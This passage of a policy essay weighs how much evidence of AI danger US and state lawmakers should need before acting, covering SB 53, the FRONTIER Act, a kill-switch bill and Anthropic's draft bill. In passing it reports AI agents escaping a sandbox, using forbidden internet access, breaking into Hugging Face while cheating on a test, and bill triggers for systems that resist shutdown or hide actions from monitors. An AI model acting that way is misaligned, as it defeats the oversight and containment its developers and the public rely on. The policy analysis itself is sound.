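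California followed in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require audits, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois are similar, but the Illinois law provides for audits. In September 2026, Newsom also signed a bill that sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

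These legislators had no conclusive evidence of catastrophic danger and didn't ask for it. Most of the measures they chose burden companies lightly, so the standard of evidence could be low. SB 53 is meant to reveal danger early, but developers must report an incident only if it caused death or injury or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face may therefore not qualify. In his order, Newsom asks the agencies how to add "loss-of-control incidents" to the list of reportable incidents.

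The strongest measures before Congress also don't require proof of danger first. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

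This would be a very heavy burden of proof to meet with present evidence. The bill would also end the pause at an odd point, when the department was ready, regardless of what anyone had learned about the danger. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by not hiring staff for it. As described, the bill would also prevent developers from retraining an existing model to remove a dangerous flaw. Neither version had become law by December.

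### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Some researchers have made a more careful version of this argument. In a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". That standard applies only to highly committal policy, so it leaves governments free to take lesser measures on weaker evidence.

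Governments have good reasons to demand strong evidence before adopting a ban or a licensing system, because these are hard to undo once companies and regulators have adapted to them. AI also changes quickly, so a strict rule may soon be out of date. And a government needs evidence about the remedy as well as the danger. If criminals can already buy dangerous biological materials too easily, regulating the sellers may protect more people than restricting AI models, and would help even if AI added nothing to the risk.

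Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to make hostile remarks about an ethnic group, for example, but it will still associate that group with worse things in subtler ways. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was. There is also no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. Much of the research depends on industry, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

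All this is a good reason to distrust a reassuring lack of evidence, but it doesn't show which way the evidence is biased overall. A company that depends on investors may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or advertise one to show how powerful its product is. Researchers who specialise in AI risk also choose what to study. If the direction of the bias is unknown, it is more sensible to get better evidence than to assume that the danger is greater than it looks.

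Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work and report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because the reports will improve understanding.

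They consider two objections. The first is that process rules burden developers, and they answer that the leading companies have already promised to do most of this voluntarily. The second is that reports will lead to stricter regulation later. They answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. Their answer about stricter regulation is convincing, but their answer about the burden on developers depends on how governments enforce the rules. If a company can't release a model until an outside assessor has finished, a slow assessor has the same effect as a temporary ban. This is the strongest part of Sacks's complaint about queues.

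Casper and colleagues also found the 2024 article too vague to be useful. For example, the article asked for a taxonomy of risks when a large public database of AI risks already existed. The 17 researchers were more specific in 2025, when they and three others proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation, and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is weak.

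The two groups now agree that governments should require companies to disclose more, and that uncertainty is no reason to delay this. They still disagree about which companies to cover. The 17 researchers warn against relying entirely on the amount of computing power used in training, because it is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues accept that this measure is crude, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well, and that a mistake would cause only some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for a reporting duty, but computing power would be a bad basis for the prison terms in Casar's bill. Neither group says how much evidence would justify a substantive rule.

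After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to a California working group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17 researchers, and they published their advice in June 2025. They counted predictions as evidence, along with observed harm, if the predictions came from sound methods such as modelling, simulation, deliberate attacks on a system and comparison with earlier technologies. By that definition, the lack of observed casualties that Lofgren cited would have shown little about whether the danger was real. The definition leaves open how much weight to give a simulation such as OpenAI's test with fake targets.

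### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, since the question combined AI with data centres and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres.

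Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal AI law by 2 December. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to commission independent audits and report incidents, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. In November Trahan was rewriting it to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

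Much of the remaining disagreement is about jurisdiction. The July version would have barred states for three years from imposing certain kinds of new duties on developers, while Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Trump responded that December with an order to challenge such laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At a panel on 1 December, a Utah Republican legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

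Before the election, Senate Republican leader John Thune was negotiating on a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in court, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Johnson, by contrast, had said that companies could "self-police". Trump's executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, and he can veto a bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

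### How far the likeness to earlier leaders holds

Trump and Johnson are more like Stalin in the spring of 1941 than like someone waiting for proof, because they say they know the warnings are false. Johnson, who remarked that he had seen this movie before, is also reasoning like an official who had watched a dozen predicted invasion dates pass. Failed predictions are a fair reason to lower one's estimate a little, but they don't show whether this warning has better evidence behind it. Stalin had a specific rival explanation, that Hitler was bluffing to extract concessions, and observers could have tested it. The claim that the warnings are a hoax is harder to test, although people who make it could say what they would expect to see by the end of 2027 if they were wrong.

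February 2020 is a closer comparison, because governments then had proof that the coronavirus spread between people, and most still waited. Congress has had strong evidence of the danger to computer systems since the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026, but by December it had passed no comprehensive law. Five months is not long for a legislature, but members of both parties gave reasons for the delay other than a lack of proof. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, asked why anyone expected Congress to manage AI when it hadn't passed a budget. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

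The politicians of 2026 have a better excuse than the earlier leaders in one way, because the people warning about AI are building it and can stop, whereas Hitler was not going to call off his invasion. Johnson made this point when he said that companies should slow down if they want to. Companies answer that rivals would overtake them, and Guthrie and Trump make the same argument about China.

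## Which measures are worth taking before the evidence is settled?

Members of Congress who disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity can still agree on some precautions, because a measure may be worth taking whoever is right. Climate change planners call such measures "no-regret". Option-preserving measures keep a stronger response possible later, though they may do little good by themselves. Other measures have greater drawbacks than they appear to.

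A measure is no-regret if it would be worth taking even if the feared danger turned out not to be real. A storm-warning system is a no-regret response to climate change, for example, because storms happen in any climate. A measure preserves an option if someone can name a later response that would be lost, or much weaker, without it.

A measure that seems to have few drawbacks may have some that its supporters haven't considered, so it helps to ask who else it would burden and how it could be stopped. The swine influenza vaccinations of 1976 seemed low-risk until some of the people vaccinated became paralysed. A measure can also seem low-risk because it does almost nothing, in which case even small drawbacks are not worth accepting.

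Preparation can make waiting much cheaper. In the earlier example of a 10 percent chance of losing 100, acting now cost 8, and waiting a year for the truth cost 8.8 on average if by then the measure prevented only a fifth of the loss. Suppose that spending 1 on preparation would let the delayed measure prevent 70 percent of the loss instead. Preparing and then waiting costs

1 + 0.1 × (8 + 30) = 4.8

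In this example, preparing and waiting is the best of the three courses at any probability between 2 and about 18 percent. An official who puts the danger at 3 percent and another who puts it at 15 percent would disagree about taking the full measure now, but both should prefer to prepare and wait. This depends on finding out within the year whether the danger is real.

### London's flood plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan was one of the first big infrastructure plans to treat the future climate as unknown. *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, by Reeder and Ranger, describes how the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England and employed Reeder, drew it up. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, opened in the 1980s and was designed to protect London from a 1-in-1,000-year storm surge until 2030. Later defences could cost up to £9 billion and would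 be hard to undo if the forecasts were wrong.

The planners started from the defences instead of the forecasts. They worked out how far the water could rise before the river walls reached their limit, before the barrier gave less than its intended protection, and before even a modified barrier would no longer be enough. A rise of about 5 metres would make it difficult to protect London in its current form. The planners then arranged the possible works into several routes, recommended one for the most likely rise, and listed what to monitor so that their successors would know when to switch routes.

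The Thames Estuary 2100 project, which plans flood defences for London and the estuary, first tested its plan against a worst-case rise of 4.2 metres in extreme water levels by 2100. Modelling during the project later cut the worst case to 2.7 metres, with 90 centimetres the most likely figure, but the near-term recommendations stayed the same. Early measures that are still recommended after such a large change in the estimate are good ones to start with.

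The agency now checks indicators such as the state of the flood defences every 5 years and updates the plan every 10, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. A review published in 2021 found that the sea was rising faster and the defences were wearing out sooner. In the update that followed, the agency required upgraded walls upstream of the barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than before. It also moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040 and kept every option open until then, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The successor should be in place by 2070, 30 years after that deadline, so waiting for the barrier to fail before choosing one would mean deciding decades too late.

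Planning this way is easier for a river than for AI. The sea rises slowly, anyone can read a tide gauge, and the agency gains nothing by misreading it. AI systems can acquire dangerous abilities within months, and the companies that sell them do most of the measuring. A similar plan for AI would need much more frequent reviews and some measurements by people who don't profit from the result.

### Fifteen goals, and the gaps that remain

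The 15 goals that Casper and colleagues set for regulators are all process rules, so none of them limits what developers may build. Nine require developers to document a model's existence, its basic design, their own risk assessment, an outsider's assessment, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing power, and procedures for shutting the model down. Two more are meant to keep developers honest by giving authorities the full documents and the public redacted versions, and by letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The remaining four call for government institutes that study AI, labels on AI-generated content, incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers.

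In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that none of Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US had fully adopted the goals on outside assessment, computing power, shutdown procedures, access to documents or their comparison in court. That comparison is now out of date. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and in the United States, the California and Illinois laws have narrowed the gaps on risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblowers and audits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced models before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. Bills in Congress on incident reporting and whistleblowers were still in committee in late November.

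| Measure | Use if no AI catastrophe was ever coming | Later response that depends on it | How it could prove expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Victims and other companies can fix ordinary flaws | Rules based on real failures | Regulators drown in trivial reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes ordinary wrongdoing | Investigating what a company conceals | Trade secrets leak |
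| Model registration | Very little | Inspecting or restricting a model that outsiders wouldn't know about | Officials keep a list that nobody uses |
| Outside evaluation | Finds ordinary faults | Restricting one model instead of all of them | Releases wait for a slow assessor |
| Security of model weights | Prevents commercial theft | Nearly every later control on the model | The strictest security slows research |
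| Shutdown capability | Limits ordinary malfunctions | Stopping a model quickly | A shutdown cuts off hospitals or power companies |
| Preparation against biological and cyber attack | Helps against natural epidemics and human criminals | Time to develop a specific remedy | Stockpiles expire and staff drift away |

Among the rules for companies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection come closest to being no-regret measures. Businesses that use Hugging Face had reason to want a prompt account of the July break-in, whatever they thought about AI causing human extinction. A whistleblower law puts very little burden on a company whose employees have nothing to report, and legislators can limit leaks by having employees take complaints to a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends both measures and adds that incident reports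 may reveal risks that existing agencies can already deal with without a new AI law.

Model registration fails the no-regret test because a list of models does no good by itself. It may preserve the option to act later, since a government can't inspect or restrict a model it doesn't know exists, but a register is worth keeping only if officials have some later step in mind. Casper and colleagues propose that developers register their most advanced models whether or not they plan to release them. That would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the agents in the July break-in.

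Outside evaluation is harder to classify. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would have a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess developers, with duties that depend on a company's revenue and resources. If an assessor only has to publish its findings, the burden is modest and the evidence is useful later, but a rule that makes releases wait for approval needs stronger evidence to justify it. Even a modest burden is hard to justify if the assessor has too little access to find anything, or if nobody would act on its findings.

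A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Securing them may be the clearest option-preserving measure, since theft can't be reversed and a stolen copy has no shutdown switch, no safeguards and no entry in a register. Companies also already have a commercial reason to prevent theft. These reasons support ordinary good security now. Protection strong enough to defeat a foreign intelligence service would be far more expensive, and it is a no-regret measure only if the weights are worth that much to the company anyway.

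### Agreeing on the trigger first

An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a specific measure if a specific sign of danger appears. Holden Karnofsky argued for using such commitments in AI in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help from it. Several developers had already included commitments like this in their safety frameworks.

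Agreeing in advance how to respond to a particular warning sign lets people settle the response before they argue about the evidence. A sceptic who thinks the sign will never appear can agree to a burdensome response because he expects it never to be used. Someone more worried gets a measure that takes effect without a new political fight if the sign appears. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested the same approach for the 1976 swine flu programme when they proposed tying mass inoculation to a second outbreak.

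A law can contain such a commitment too. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would work like this:

1. Outside structured testing, an AI system resists a lawful shutdown, hides a capability or action from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage also counts.
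2. The company reports the incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.
3. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and may order a proportionate response. This could be anything from suspending some users to shutting the system down.
4. The company complies, preserves the model and its records, warns users and confirms that it has done so. Officials then verify this.
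5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while he does. If he hasn't answered in five days, the answer is no. The company also has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as allowing orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary can't issue an order until an incident "has occurred". But it would still let officials act on a precursor to catastrophe, such as a system hiding what it is doing from a monitor, even if the system hasn't hurt anyone yet.

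The trigger might not have covered the break-in that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, while the July attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. Officials and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued about this while the attack continued, and an agreed trigger is supposed to prevent that argument. The reporting deadline is also too long, since the agents did most of their damage in a few days.

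A clearer trigger would be an AI system's unauthorised access to a computer outside its developer's control, whether or not a test was under way. Either the victim or the developer could report it. The FRONTIER Act's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk", doesn't require anything to have happened, but two officials looking at the same evidence could easily disagree about whether it applied. The officers Copple watched disagreed in the same way about "unambiguous warning".

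Promises can also change, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did. The Environment Agency changed its plan too, but it brought a deadline forward in response to measurements it had said in advance it would take. Revising a commitment when the evidence changes is fine. It is more worrying when the party that bears the burden of a commitment can revise it alone, just when it would have to act. A commitment written into law is harder to drop quietly, though Congress could still amend it.

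### Compliance costs and rules that age badly

On 16 September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed a separate kill switch bill through the Senate. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy answered that another study could mean more delay.

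Paul's worry would be fair for a badly drafted bill, but the House version covers only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, from companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A doctor's prescription software would almost certainly be exempt. The revenue test may exempt too much, though, because read literally it could leave out a powerful model in its first year on sale, when officials know least about it. Paul's committee would be useful if it could find something that would change his vote, and it could work while companies prepared ways to shut down their models.

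Rules can also become tied to the technology legislators had in mind when they wrote them. A 2025 bill would have required the Energy Department to test any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will pass a fixed threshold like that. A threshold of $100 million in training costs would instead miss dangerous models, because developers will eventually be able to train today's most dangerous model for less. Neither threshold should be permanent, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to change what is measured as well as the number. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security update its definitions every year, which is sensible, though a department can neglect the updates or use them to extend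 its powers.

Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that early choices tend to last, and they take this as a reason to build safety in from the start. If early choices tend to last, that is equally a reason to avoid heavy rules that legislators would regret, so it supports light measures with a review date.

### False reassurance, and cheap steps in place of needed ones

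Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that a federal standard could become a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the government required instead of competing to be safer. Checklists do carry this risk. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with its rivals'. This is meant to have the opposite effect, since a company that did only the minimum would look bad beside one that did more. Whether it would work depends on judges understanding the documents and on companies not all agreeing to write the same bland text.

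Even a working shutdown switch could be falsely reassuring. A company can stop a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that users have downloaded or thieves have copied. Engineers would also have to practise shutting the model down, so that they find out before an emergency whether something like a hospital's records depends on it. The US House of Representatives bill tells the secretary to consider whether companies should be able to move such operations to a backup or an earlier version.

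Thierer also objects to the power to issue orders. He called a government kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", especially over a technology that carries speech. Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly for this reason. Developers could keep the ability to shut a model down without giving the government that power, and Kennedy's bill would leave the decision with the companies. That would be a much lighter measure, but in July the company that would have held the switch had missed the warning signs. Requiring an incident before the secretary can give an order is a reasonable compromise if "incident" is clearly defined.

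Some opponents fear that light rules will lead to heavier ones. A trigger agreed in advance partly answers this objection, because everyone can see what the next step would be and what would have to happen first. Nothing can stop a later Congress from going further.

Light rules may also take the place of heavier ones that turn out to be necessary. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu presents his bill as a targeted measure that wouldn't dictate how companies build their models, and he and Representative Brett Guthrie both reject a slowdown. They may be right, but a legislator who has voted for a kill switch can tell voters that he has dealt with AI, and may then feel less pressure to do more. The Thames plan guards against this by combining years of cheap maintenance with a fixed date for the expensive decision. A kill switch law could do something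 similar by requiring Congress to vote on stronger rules within a set time after the first reported incident.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that nobody can usefully estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Given this uncertainty, they argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce because the knowledge of how to build models spreads, and that they leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could do widespread damage.

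Many resilience measures are no-regret, meaning they are worth taking even if the warnings about AI prove wrong. Software companies that fix flaws quickly are safer from human hackers as well as from AI agents. A health service that can detect a new pathogen early and make vaccines fast would be useful in the next natural epidemic, as the start of the Covid-19 pandemic showed. These measures also work whichever country's model an attacker uses, so they avoid the argument about China. But the no-regret test supports only as much spending as ordinary dangers would justify. A tenfold increase in vaccine capacity might be worthwhile only if AI has made an engineered epidemic more likely, and the evidence for that is still disputed.

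Resilience can help people learn from a cyber attack and repair the damage, but nobody recovers from extinction. Resilience looks sufficient if, like Narayanan and Kapoor, one considers that sort of catastrophe much less likely than many forecasters do. Relying on it alone therefore requires a judgement about a probability that they say nobody can estimate, though they could fairly reply that the restrictions might make matters worse.

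Temporary restrictions can also improve resilience. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5, for example, gave its partners a chance to repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. The head start helps only if the defenders finish in time, so a developer that limits access for this reason should say how long the restriction will last and how many systems its partners have repaired.

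## What standard of evidence for AI danger can be defended?

Measures that are useful anyway need little evidence of danger, but a government may also have to decide whether to stop a model. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, ended a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?*, by discussing how much evidence different actions need. He thought relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing a suspect oil in a workplace. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel at home that they disliked, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar that they liked.

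These examples depend mostly on how much harm a false alarm would do. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

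Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. That is good advice for a laboratory testing an AI model, but a judge or minister has to say yes or no, so Rudner's argument still applies to them. His point can be expressed as a number, the action threshold, which is the cost of a measure divided by the harm it would prevent.

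### What has to be shown

A standard of evidence sets how sure someone must be, but people also have to agree on what they must be sure of. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The leading opinion said the regulator had to show that existing exposure more likely than not posed a "significant risk", and that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. The regulator therefore had to be more than 50 percent sure that the risk was significant, but the chance of death could be far below 50 percent.

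The same distinction matters for AI. A model may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it may still be more likely than not that the model adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of one. If a law sets the standard only as "more likely than not", it is unclear whether the government has to show that the model will probably cause a catastrophe or that it probably adds some risk of one. The second is much easier to show.

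### Five standards, tried on real cases

If OpenAI had demanded conclusive proof of danger, it could have tightened its tests only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Even the break-in didn't prove a catastrophic danger, so a government that demanded proof of one would still have been waiting in December. Demanding conclusive proof does make sense when a measure can't be undone and waiting is safe. For example, a government could reasonably ask for something close to proof before requiring a company to destroy a model that was switched off and well guarded, because it would lose little by leaving the model in storage.

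American courts use "clear and convincing evidence" for some serious decisions outside criminal law. The standard has no official number, though judges tend to put it at around 75 percent. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court chose it for confining people to psychiatric hospitals against their will. The court thought "more likely than not" gave them too little protection. It rejected "beyond a reasonable doubt" partly because it doubted that a state could ever prove to that standard, with the available science, that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

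OpenAI probably had clear and convincing evidence that GPT-6 Astra had dangerous hacking ability by 1 September 2026, when it finished its further tests. Under this standard, the company would have restricted internal work on the model only then, 25 days later than it did.

The "more likely than not" standard would have produced different results for two other models. In the biology trial with 153 novices, the estimated chance that AI helped at all was about 86 percent, which easily meets the standard. But the trial didn't show that AI made a large difference, so it would not meet the standard if a government had to show a large effect. The results appeared almost nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, so a company that waited for the results would have left those safeguards off until then. The standard would probably have prevented the June suspension of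 Fable 5 if officials had first compared that model with others.

A risk meets the standard of "foreseeable and material risk" if a reasonable person could have expected that the harm might happen and the risk is big enough to matter. The harm need not be probable. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using forbidden internet access. From then on, an escape was foreseeable by this standard. Hindsight makes it look easier to foresee than it was, but the appropriate response at that point was only to investigate the agent and check the sandbox.

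"Cannot rule out" would have allowed the earliest action, and developers have already used it for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. But nobody can rule out much, so an official could use the phrase against any new model, and a sceptic could fairly answer that it describes the official's ignorance instead of the model. The standard is easier to defend when a developer has run a test that could have ruled out the danger, and the model scored too high for the test to do so. Even then it justifies only measures that are temporary or impose little burden, such as OpenAI's restrictions on internal work with Astra.

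### Two legal texts with the same numbers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with Anthropic's endorsement. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

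- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A risk has to meet both the law's weapons condition and its casualty threshold, though short descriptions of the law sometimes present them as alternatives. Help with a weapon that could injure only ten people would fall outside the definition. So would information that people could find in much the same form without AI, so the definition already partly accounts for uplift.

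A risk can meet the definition even if its probability is low, but the harm must be large. SB 53 uses the definition only to impose light duties such as disclosure, and gives nobody the power to stop a model.

Anthropic used the same figures for a much stronger measure in a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, which it was showing to congressional offices by September 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a power to block a model's release or use only if the risk is both foreseeable and imminent and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names a fourth danger that is not on that list, AI systems that automate AI research.

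Under Anthropic's AI bill, outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. To suspend the model, the department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and no other federal agency or official could suspend it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

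The word "imminent" in the draft would probably have left the government with no power to act in either August or September. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the top level of the company's danger scale, but nobody could have told a judge that a billion-dollar attack was about to happen. By September OpenAI was sure of the capability, but the danger still depended on who used the model and whether the safeguards held.

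The July break-in might not have met the legal test either. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge would have had to predict such harm from agents that were trying to cheat on a test. The attack was also over within days, leaving little time for a report, a petition and a hearing.

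The draft bill also doesn't say how likely the harm must be, which leaves the most important part of the standard to the first judge to apply it. An "imminent risk" of killing more than 50 people could mean a 5 percent or a 90 percent chance next week. If the judge required a probability above 50 percent, the government could not stop a model with a 40 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, though that amounts to 400 expected deaths.

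### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Several AI safety advocates attacked the draft after Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in a blog post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the Commerce Department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the imminent catastrophe. The judge would then have to weigh the harm of stopping the model, but the draft did not mention the harm of letting it continue.

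Calvin also pointed out that the draft seemed to prevent states from suspending a model, and he thought it could therefore leave people less protected than existing law does. That is the critics' most serious point, since even a weak federal power is an improvement unless it replaces stronger state powers, in which case it may be worse than none.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. He worried that evaluators would need no licence, so they would compete to offer developers the least demanding audit at the lowest price. But he thought a weaker emergency power might make sense to someone who didn't trust a president to use such a power fairly.

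Anthropic had reason for that distrust, because the government had forced its best models offline in June. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing for Lawfare, called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". According to S&P Global, an official named Kessler defended it by saying that such letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency review as licences. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a released model, including how severe a problem has to be. Published criteria would have helped in June, because Anthropic could have argued about whether the bypass met them.

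Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He said the harm figures came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He pointed to changes made after the summer's incidents, such as letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement. Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. If so, it would not have prevented an order like the one in June, and it's unclear how this fits with the clause that bars other agencies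 from suspending a model.

Cimino compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace law is stricter than the draft, and he seems to be right. Under that law, a judge can act on a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm to a single worker. The judge can order a stop before hearing from the employer, but the order lasts at most five days. If Congress copied that procedure for AI, the government could stop a model quickly and would then have to justify the order within the week. That seems better than the June order, which lasted 18 days without a hearing, or the draft, under which the government would have to win its case before stopping a model.

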